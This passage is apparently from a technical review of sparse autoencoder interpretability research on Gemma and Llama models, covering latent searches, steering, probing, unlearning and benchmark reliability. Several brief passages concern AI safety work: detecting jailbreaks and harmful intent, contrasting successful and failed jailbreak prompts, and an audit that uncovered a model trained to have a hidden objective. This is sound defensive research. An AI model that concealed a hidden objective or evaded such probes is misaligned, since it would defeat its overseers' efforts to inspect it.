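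- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The next table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test takes latents from one word, such as "Tokyo", and inserts them at another, such as "Paris". Its score averages how well this changes the intended fact (the country) and how well it leaves other facts alone (the language).

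| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but that claim is based on the strongest baseline for each test, and no single baseline came close to the fully trained SAEs on every test. Across all models, layers and variants, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, significantly higher probing scores in 21 of 30, and significantly higher editing scores in 20 of 30. With only three seeds per comparison, the lack of a significant difference is not good evidence that two methods are equal.

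The editing scores also need care because an edit that changes nothing would average 0.5, scoring 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one. This near-tie mostly shows that neither dictionary could edit the model. The tie at layer 12 of Gemma is more informative.

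Label scores were among the closest results, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen dictionary and 0.90 for the fully trained one. But a label test depends on when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and this baseline trains the encoder without restriction. Label scores therefore hardly test the decoder direction, which steering and circuit tracing depend on. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

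The soft-frozen directions are also far from fully random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature it moved towards, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly argue that a soft-frozen direction is extremely unlikely to align closely with any given feature, but it can still have a large component along one.

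The paper's test on synthetic data, which is harder to explain away, used 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of dictionary all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. Matryoshka found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

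The synthetic features were probably more crowded than those in the suites, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions rather than 100 in 2,304. They also occurred independently, unlike real features. Still, when all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK only 3 of the 3,200, so one type of dictionary can fail where another succeeds. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

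Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Stability across seeds would probably separate the trained dictionaries from these baselines more clearly than those tests do. If two soft-frozen latents with different random starts both moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, their similarity would be only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. A substantial share of latents in fully trained dictionaries pass that threshold, so at least those latents have moved towards something the runs have in common.

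The frozen baselines didn't include transcoders. Someone could repeat the Dallas experiment using Gemma 2 2B transcoders with frozen decoders, and check whether swapping "Texas" latents for "California" ones still changes the output from Austin to Sacramento.

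## Case studies that search a whole suite

A researcher can search a suite without its labels by comparing two sets of text that differ in one respect, such as French and English versions of the same sentences. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activation of every latent at every layer, and ranks the latents by how differently they respond. The narrow residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B have 26 × 16,384 = 425,984 latents to rank. The researcher then changes the top latents while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes, because a latent can respond to a difference that the model never uses.

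### Names the model knows and names it doesn't

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that mark whether a model can recall facts about a name. They took between 7,487 and 10,895 each of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete facts about them, such as a film's director. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

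For every latent, they compared how often it was active at the last token of each name:

separation = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. The researchers wanted latents that work for any type of name, so they ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. A latent that scores 0.5 on all four types would beat one that scores 0.95 on players and zero on the rest. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens.

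With so many candidates, some will score well by luck. If there are 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown names, and every latent fires on a random half of them, the standard error of each score is about 0.022, and the best of 425,984 latents should score about 0.10. A much higher score is unlikely to be luck, especially if it holds for all four types.

The best latents were in the middle layers. Scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for known names fires on "Michael Jordan", and the top latent for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguishes the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

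To test the latents, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Gemma Scope has no chat dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, so they used directions from the base model's dictionaries. They added a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-name latent made the model decline to answer almost every question, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, where the unaltered model had declined to answer.

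These additions were about twice as long as the residual stream. If the added direction is perpendicular to the original activation, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the added direction, so later layers receive an activation unlike any in normal use. The effect also depended on the exact strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unaltered model answered Berlin, although it had no information about him. With the direction added at strengths of 200 to 400, the model declined to answer, but at 500 it began describing him as a professional soccer player. The main experiment used strengths from 400 to 550.

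A second test gives better evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-name direction. The researchers altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along that direction, and refusals fell sharply. This evidence is better because the edit adds nothing to the activations, although it also removes any part of other features that lies along that direction.

They then looked for a mechanism. Two attention heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, carry facts about a name, such as "Clippers" and "Raptors" for Kawhi Leonard, to the end of the prompt. Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. The researchers compared each latent's effect on the attention heads in later layers with that of ten random latents. The table gives the number of these comparisons in which the latent changed attention significantly more in the expected direction.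 It also shows what share of 283 songs, all released after the models' training data ended, activated each latent.

| Model | New songs activating the known latent | New songs activating the unknown latent | Known latent raises attention | Unknown latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

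In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-name latent barely affected attention, but the second-ranked one passed nine of the ten comparisons. The latent that responds most clearly to a contrast may not be the one later layers use, so testing several is worthwhile. The unknown-name latent also missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models, even though the models can't have known them. Some of the titles may have appeared in older text with another meaning.

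A "known" latent might just mark predictable text rather than knowledge, since familiar names are easier to predict token by token. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given to the token, which they considered negligible. But the known-name latent in Gemma 2 2B, which had that correlation, fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and such a rare latent can't correlate strongly with something that varies on every token. If we treat the latent as simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens it fires on are about 0.87 standard deviations more predictable than average, so it may partly track predictability. The unknown-name latent in the same model had a correlation of zero.

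The search worked in Llama Scope too. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and removing it lowered them, but adding the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals. The evidence is therefore much better for a latent that marks unfamiliar names than for one that marks familiar ones. The effects on refusals were weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in 2B.

The search could have missed latents that each recognise only one type of unfamiliar name, such as players or songs. Each would have scored near zero on the other types and dropped out of the ranking. The search also covered only the last token of each name.

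### Latents for particular languages

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a contrast that is easier to control. They took the same sentences in ten languages from Flores-200, a collection of translations, so the texts differed mainly in language. For each residual-stream latent in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they calculated

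ν = (mean activation in one language) − (average of the means in the other nine)

In most languages, one latent at each layer scored much higher than the rest, and in some the second-highest latent also scored high. The pattern was similar in all three models. The later tests excluded English because it is the main language of most models and often behaves differently.

Language-specific latents respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as that of the current word. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French noun activated the Spanish latent more, and the French latent less, when it followed the start of a Spanish sentence than when it appeared alone. The effect was larger in later layers and smaller for Korean nouns.

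For the causal test, they removed the directions of the top two latents for a language, one layer at a time:

x′ = x − d (dᵀx)

where d is a direction of length one. In Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose much more on text in that language than on text in the others, though the size of the effect varied a lot between layers. This operation removes everything along d, even on tokens where the latent is off, so it can do more damage than switching off the latent.

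Removing the two French directions together sometimes raised the loss on French by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Each direction may act as a backup for the other, so a researcher who removed only one might conclude that the model hardly used it.

The score ν can rank a latent with large activations above one that is more specific to a language. This probably explains why, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish. Suppose one latent has a mean activation of 100 in French, 60 in Spanish and zero elsewhere, while another has a mean of 20 in French and zero elsewhere. Only the second is specific to French, but it scores 20, while the first scores 100 − 60/9 = 93.3. The separation score for known and unknown names avoids this problem because it measures how often a latent fires, not how strongly.

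### Following a latent through the layers

Searches like these return a different latent at every layer, but the top Spanish latents at layers 10 and 11 might represent the same feature. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched latents between layers using only the dictionaries' weights. Their method pairs each latent with exactly one latent in the next layer, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the weights.

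Residual stream vectors get longer in later layers, so equivalent latents can have different typical strengths. To correct for this, the researchers divided each latent's encoder row by its threshold and multiplied its decoder vector by the same number. This leaves the latent's contribution to the reconstruction unchanged, but makes the length of its decoder vector reflect the scale of the activations at that layer. GPT-4o mini compared the Neuronpedia labels of matched latents and judged more pairs to have the same meaning after this adjustment.

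In the narrow dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, latents followed forward from layers 10, 12 and 20 drifted gradually in meaning but stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. The 16 dictionaries from layer 10 onwards have 262,144 latents in total. If every feature lasted exactly five layers, these would describe only about 52,000 different features. This rough estimate suggests how much a suite's total latent count overstates the number of concepts.

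Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning according to the labels. Part of this apparent change between early layers comes from the dictionaries, so the result doesn't show that early features last only one layer. Neuronpedia's default dictionaries for the early layers vary widely in sparsity, with an L0 of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar L0 values, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better.

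Gemma Scope's shared random seed probably doesn't explain most of these matches. If it did, we would expect latents with the same index number to match, but pairing them by number gave high errors.

The researchers also skipped a layer of the model, using the matched latents to estimate its output. This did little damage when the skipped layer came after layer 10, but reusing the previous layer's reconstruction, with no matching, worked at least as well. One layer changes the residual stream only slightly, so this test provides little evidence about whether the matched latents have the same role. The researchers repeated the layer-skipping test on Llama 3.1 8B, but not the label comparison that produced the five-layer estimate.

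One-to-one pairing assigns every latent a match, even if its feature first appears at that layer. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They compared each residual-stream latent with every decoder direction in the previous layer's residual stream and in the outputs of the current layer's attention and MLP. The highest similarities suggest where the latent came from.

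| Best match in the previous residual stream | Best match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Weak | Carried over unchanged |
| Close | Close | Existing feature, modified in this layer |
| Weak | Close | New in this layer |
| Weak | Weak | Unexplained |

Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries describe the head outputs before mixing, so the researchers had to train their own.

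They tested the links by removing a latent's closest match and checking whether the latent switched off. The test covered 13,106 active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, which is some evidence that similarity between directions reflects a causal link. But when a latent had active matches in more than one place, switching it off usually required removing all of them. Many latents stayed on even after removal left them with no active match. In a separate analysis of four kinds of text, the largest group of active latents had no active match to begin with.

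A latent can also match weakly because it combines several others. If it is an equal mixture of four perpendicular directions, its cosine similarity to each is only 0.5, so a search for a single close match may miss all four.

Linking latents across layers can help with steering. Laptev and colleagues started from ten latents for physics topics, traced related ones in other layers, and suppressed them while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics. Suppressing latents in many layers reduced the scientific content with less damage to the writing than suppressing them in one layer. The test used only one prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged the results.

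The links may also explain some surprising effects of steering. Earlier researchers had found that strongly amplifying a layer-12 latent for mentions of London made Gemma 2 2B write about fashion and exhibitions. When Laptev and colleagues traced this latent back, they found latents for fashion in earlier layers. This explanation is plausible, but they already knew about the effect when they looked for its cause. A stronger test would be to predict a latent's side effects from its links before anyone steers with it.

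For Llama Scope, Laptev and colleagues repeated only the analysis of which latents are active together. The changes from early to late layers were similar to those in Gemma, but links to the attention output were much more common. They suspect that their own attention dictionaries for Gemma were poorly trained.

### The arrangement of a whole dictionary

A dictionary can also be studied as a cloud of points, one for each decoder direction. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether latents that fire in the same texts also point in similar directions. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents and recorded which layer-12 latents fired in each block of 256 tokens. Of several measures of how often two latents occur together, the most useful was the phi coefficient:

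φ = (both × neither − only first × only second) / √(first × not first × second × not second)

where each word stands for a number of blocks. Suppose that, out of 1,000 blocks, each latent fires in 100 and both fire in 40. Then φ is (40 × 840 − 60 × 60) / 90,000 = 0.33. If they shared only 10 blocks, as expected by chance, φ would be zero.

The researchers used these values to divide the dictionary's latents into groups, without using their directions. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The groups also occupied different regions of the cloud. Their overlap with groups based on direction alone was 954 standard deviations above chance. A classifier that predicted a latent's group from its direction was 74 standard deviations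 better than one given random directions.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how neatly the groups separate. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. If training splits one general concept into 20 specific latents, those latents will probably have similar directions and activate on similar documents, so part of the structure could come from how the dictionary divides concepts. A second dictionary trained from another seed would show whether the large groups stay the same when individual latents change.

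The cloud's overall shape varied between layers. Li and colleagues measured the variance of the directions along each of the cloud's 100 widest axes. The variance along the k-th axis was roughly proportional to k raised to a negative power, with an exponent of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. The 100th axis therefore has about 11% of the variance of the first at layer 12, compared with about a third at the other two layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions. They also describe the latents there as strongly clustered, but their clustering measure is lower in those layers, which by their own definition would mean less clustering.

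In a third search, Li and colleagues looked for parallel steps among the decoder directions. In older language models, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". They calculated the differences between pairs of latents (a 16K-wide dictionary has about 268 million ordered pairs) and grouped similar ones, but the groups were mostly noise.

They then examined the model's own activations for word pairs with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals. Here too, the steps were far from parallel at first, partly because the direction with the most variation at layer 0 mainly tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern". After they removed dimensions like this one, the steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern became nearly parallel. Their method chooses the dimensions that best separate the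 known relations, so it would make the steps look somewhat more parallel even by chance. Still, the result shows how unrelated variation can hide structure from a search.

All of this work used Gemma 2 2B, and the researchers didn't change any latents to see whether the model uses the geometry.

### Chat behaviour and Gemma Scope 2

The main results in these studies come from dictionaries trained on base models. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for the chat models at every layer, so it is a better starting point for studying refusals or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). For the 4B chat model, the wide residual-stream dictionaries have 262,144 latents at each of 34 layers, or about 8.9 million in total. This is about 21 times as many as in the search on Gemma 2 2B, but the highest score expected by chance rises only from about 4.6 to 5.2 standard errors.

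The choice of prompts is a bigger problem than the number of latents. If most successful jailbreaks use role-play and most failed ones don't, the top latent may only detect fiction. A better contrast would pair each successful prompt with a failed one that has nearly the same wording.

Each chat dictionary began as a copy of a base dictionary, so a researcher could also check whether the latent with the same number in the base dictionary responds to the same contrast. This would directly test the idea, which Ferrando and colleagues' results support, that chat training often reuses mechanisms the base model already has.

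### Why a failed search is weak evidence

One latent that passes the tests is enough to show that a model uses a direction for recognising unfamiliar names. A claim that the model has no such direction assumes that the search would have found one if it existed. For that, the dictionary must have a latent for the feature, the text must activate it, the score must rank it highly, and the filters must keep it.

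A search that ranks latents one at a time can miss a feature even when the dictionary covers it well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs cover curved structures in a model's activations with many localised, partly redundant latents. Suppose 20 latents each fire on a different 5% of unknown names and never on known ones. Each would have a separation score of only 0.05, although together they would identify every unknown name.

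The next table compares the two outcomes for someone who initially thinks the model is equally likely to represent a concept or not. The success rates are assumptions.

| Method | Finds a latent if the concept is represented | Finds one if it isn't | Probability after finding one | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Ranking and a causal test | 50% | 2% | 96% | 34% |

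The causal test makes a positive result much more convincing because it removes most false positives. But it doesn't recover latents the ranking missed, so a negative result is no more informative than before.

A negative result is more informative when researchers know how often their search misses something that is there. Li and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to identify it. One team did so quickly by prompting the model to show concerning behaviour, seeing which latents were active, and then looking at the training data that activated the same latents. Repeating this exercise on Gemma 3 with many hidden objectives, some common in the training data and some rare, would measure the miss rate of searches of Gemma Scope 2.

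## Comparisons with simpler methods

If a suite's latents match the concepts a model represents, a researcher should be able to pick out the latent for a given concept and use it. Researchers can test this by using latents to detect a concept in text, make the model write about it, or remove what the model knows about it. Simpler methods can do all three without a dictionary, often from a written instruction or a few hundred labelled examples.

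### Classifiers built on latents

A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. It has thousands of weights to fit, so with little data it can easily fit coincidental patterns. A probe restricted to a few latents has fewer weights, and if those latents represent real concepts, it should perform better when data is scarce or unreliable.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on dictionary latents with classifiers trained on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or an address is in Manhattan. They took the activation at the last token of each text in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and encoded it with a Gemma Scope dictionary. They then fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between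 the two classes. For the raw activations, they trained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

The researchers scored each method by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Where possible, they tested whether adding SAE probes to the five baselines would help someone who picks the best method on validation data. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89. The user would pick the SAE probe, so having it available lowers the test AUC by 0.01.

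| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Selected on 14 of 113 tasks; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of labels corrupted | Worse on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

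Kantamneni and colleagues also report replicating their core results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

In one of the shifted tasks, recognising the phrase "living room", a latent labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any of 15 translations, and it didn't fire on the French one at all. So it represents the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

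Earlier work at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this approach, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the baseline still saw only one token. When they added a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing like this once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

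How much this counts against a suite as an inventory of the model's features is debatable. A probe learns its direction from labeled examples of the concept it is tested on, while the dictionary is trained without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing. An accurate inventory could therefore do slightly worse than a probe. It shouldn't fail the way the living-room latent did, because that latent had a narrower meaning than its label.

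### Harmful requests, and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. Ordinary linear probes performed nearly perfectly and the SAE probes did worse, although the team had expected sparse probes on good latents to pick up fewer spurious correlations than probes on the whole activation. They also note that linear probes need little compute.

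In the post, the team said it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment "as a result of this and parallel work". Harmful intent is a single task, and the baseline left almost no room for improvement on it, so it could not have shown a large advantage for SAEs. The decision makes more sense given the 113 tasks above, where SAEs had more room to improve on the baselines.

The team still released Gemma Scope 2. In its technical paper, Google DeepMind says it is interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical uses such as debugging strange model behaviour, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". It also asks other researchers to look for tasks for measuring SAEs against simple baselines, and to compare steering with latents to steering with ordinary vectors.

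This is consistent with the earlier post. A probe can detect harmful intent, but it doesn't show the steps that led the model to refuse. The transcoders at every layer are meant to trace those steps. The negative results on probing don't test that use, so evidence for it has to come from circuit studies and their interventions.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, with 500 for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

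GPT-4o mini wrote examples containing each concept, and most of the competing methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. The simplest of these is difference in means:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The researcher detects the concept by taking the dot product of v with a new activation, and steers the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations, as with a latent's decoder direction.

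For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2, for example, give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A method that forces the concept in by making the text unreadable therefore scores poorly. The results in the table are averages over the four layers.

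| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for each concept and trains it jointly for detection and steering.

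The two rows for latents are the most informative about the suite. Latents chosen by their Neuronpedia labels detected the labelled concept poorly, scoring 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the best latent instead, the score rose to 0.917. So the dictionary usually contained a latent that tracked the concept, but searching by label found the wrong one. This is only modest evidence of the dictionary's coverage, because a classifier that just counted words scored 0.914 on the same texts, so a latent could do well by responding to typical words.

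Better detection did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe, which uses no dictionary, had the same gap between detection and steering, ranking among the best methods at the first and the worst at the second. The latents' low steering scores cannot be due to their using a single direction, because ReFT-r1 also uses one and scored more than three times as high.

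Prompting has an advantage here because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Difference in means has no such advantage, but it still beat the labelled latents on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. The lead is real but fairly small, and both methods scored far below prompting.

### Whether the latents were badly chosen

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, argue that such comparisons use the wrong latents. They give each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is high if the latent fires on those tokens, and the output score is high if amplifying the latent makes the model produce them.

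In Gemma Scope, latents with high output scores worked much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept. This would explain why choosing latents by how well they detect a concept didn't help in AxBench. It also fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that labels based on a latent's effects predict those effects better. Arad and colleagues tested only residual-stream latents, one at a time.

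In a newer reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also changed the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs in each forum and gave each latent its own steering strength. On the AxBench scale, these latents came close to the published LoRA score for several forums, well above what Wu and colleagues had reported for latents, but prompting was still better.

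The LoRA and latent scores aren't directly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, while the latents steered towards Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The latent result also covers only the 50 best pairs, so it describes the most usable latents in the dictionary rather than typical ones.

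The experiment shows that labels accounted for a good part of the poor result. The new labels nearly closed the gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept, the only rating that depends on the label. One hundred random latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark. Selection also mattered separately, because the latents that the procedure chose steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels. The output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that Arad and colleagues' explanation is only partial.

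A single latent may also capture only part of a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, and the paper suggests adding those that feature splitting has separated from the main one. This may improve steering, but finding these latents requires a probe, so the dictionary no longer replaces the simpler method.

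Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it will be useful in products. They value it as a way to check labels, because a label that correctly predicts what a latent makes the model write is unlikely to reflect a quirk of one dataset.

### Removing knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) describe an early attempt to make Gemma models forget knowledge. They used multiple-choice biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons, and worked with the chat versions of Gemma 2B, from the first Gemma generation, and Gemma 2 2B.

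Changing a single biology latent made the model fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects on other subjects. To cover more topics, the researchers had to change several latents at once. The side effects were then similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing technique that finetunes the model. They concluded that either SAEs or the methods of intervening on them would have to improve for this approach to compete.

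Setting the biology latents to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to push them to negative values, which latents never take in normal use. The failure of zeroing is more relevant to the inventory than the side effects are, because if a few latents held all of the model's knowledge about a topic, zeroing them would remove it. The failure suggests that other latents, or the reconstruction error, carried the same knowledge. A strong negative push can disrupt the model's answers even when researchers have found only some of the relevant latents.

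### Whether better reconstruction gives better results

If the suites fail at these tasks because their dictionaries are imperfect, more accurate dictionaries should do better. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They scored these SAEs and some of Gemma Scope's dictionaries on eight metrics, which cover reconstruction, automated labels, absorption, probing with very few latents, unlearning and three tests of whether a researcher can change one concept without disturbing others.

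Reconstruction didn't reliably predict the other scores. On the main set of Gemma dictionaries, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK ones but did best on five of the eight metrics. Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and label scores, but for most types they worsened absorption and made concepts harder to separate. Similarly, in Kantamneni and colleagues' probing tests, newer SAE types did slightly better than older ones, but not significantly. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic dictionaries explained most of the variance but missed most of the features.

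The benchmark also has problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran its tests five times on the same 65K-wide Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column of the table gives the smallest score difference between two dictionaries, each tested once, that is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
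|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests delete latents. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier has learned a false link, for instance that doctors are men, and deleting the latents for gender should repair the classifier. In targeted probe perturbation, deleting the latents for one profession should damage only the classifier for that profession. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either test. The most reliable test was the version of probing built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, though even this had limited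 ability to distinguish variants of one type of SAE.

Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, including both of the rejected tests. The other three are probing, the test of editing facts about a city, and absorption, which Chanin didn't audit. The case for the Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2 is therefore weaker than the original count suggests, although the lead on absorption was large. The broader finding still holds, because the probing results support it without either rejected test.

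Karvonen and colleagues mostly compare dictionaries with each other. They acknowledge that methods without an SAE do better on several of their tasks, so even the dictionary that scores highest on the benchmark can be a worse choice than one of these methods.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they concern only tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, as in probing and steering. A method that can learn from examples of the concept has an advantage in those tasks. The paper recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts the researcher doesn't already have in mind. For example, an auditor looking for unsuspected concepts that bias a model's answers can't train a probe without knowing what to label.

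The distinction fits the benchmarks, which all begin with a named concept. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tried discovery, by looking for faults in their own datasets. One dataset contains texts labeled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. Because of this result, the researchers noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

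Their other discovery was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent for ungrammatical text fired on many sentences that CoLA labels grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. A logistic regression probe flagged similar sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones, plausibly because the probe had learned from the wrong labels and the latent hadn't. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. For instance, a latent that was correct on 60% of the mislabelled quarter and 80% of the rest would be right 75% of the time overall, the same as the original labels.

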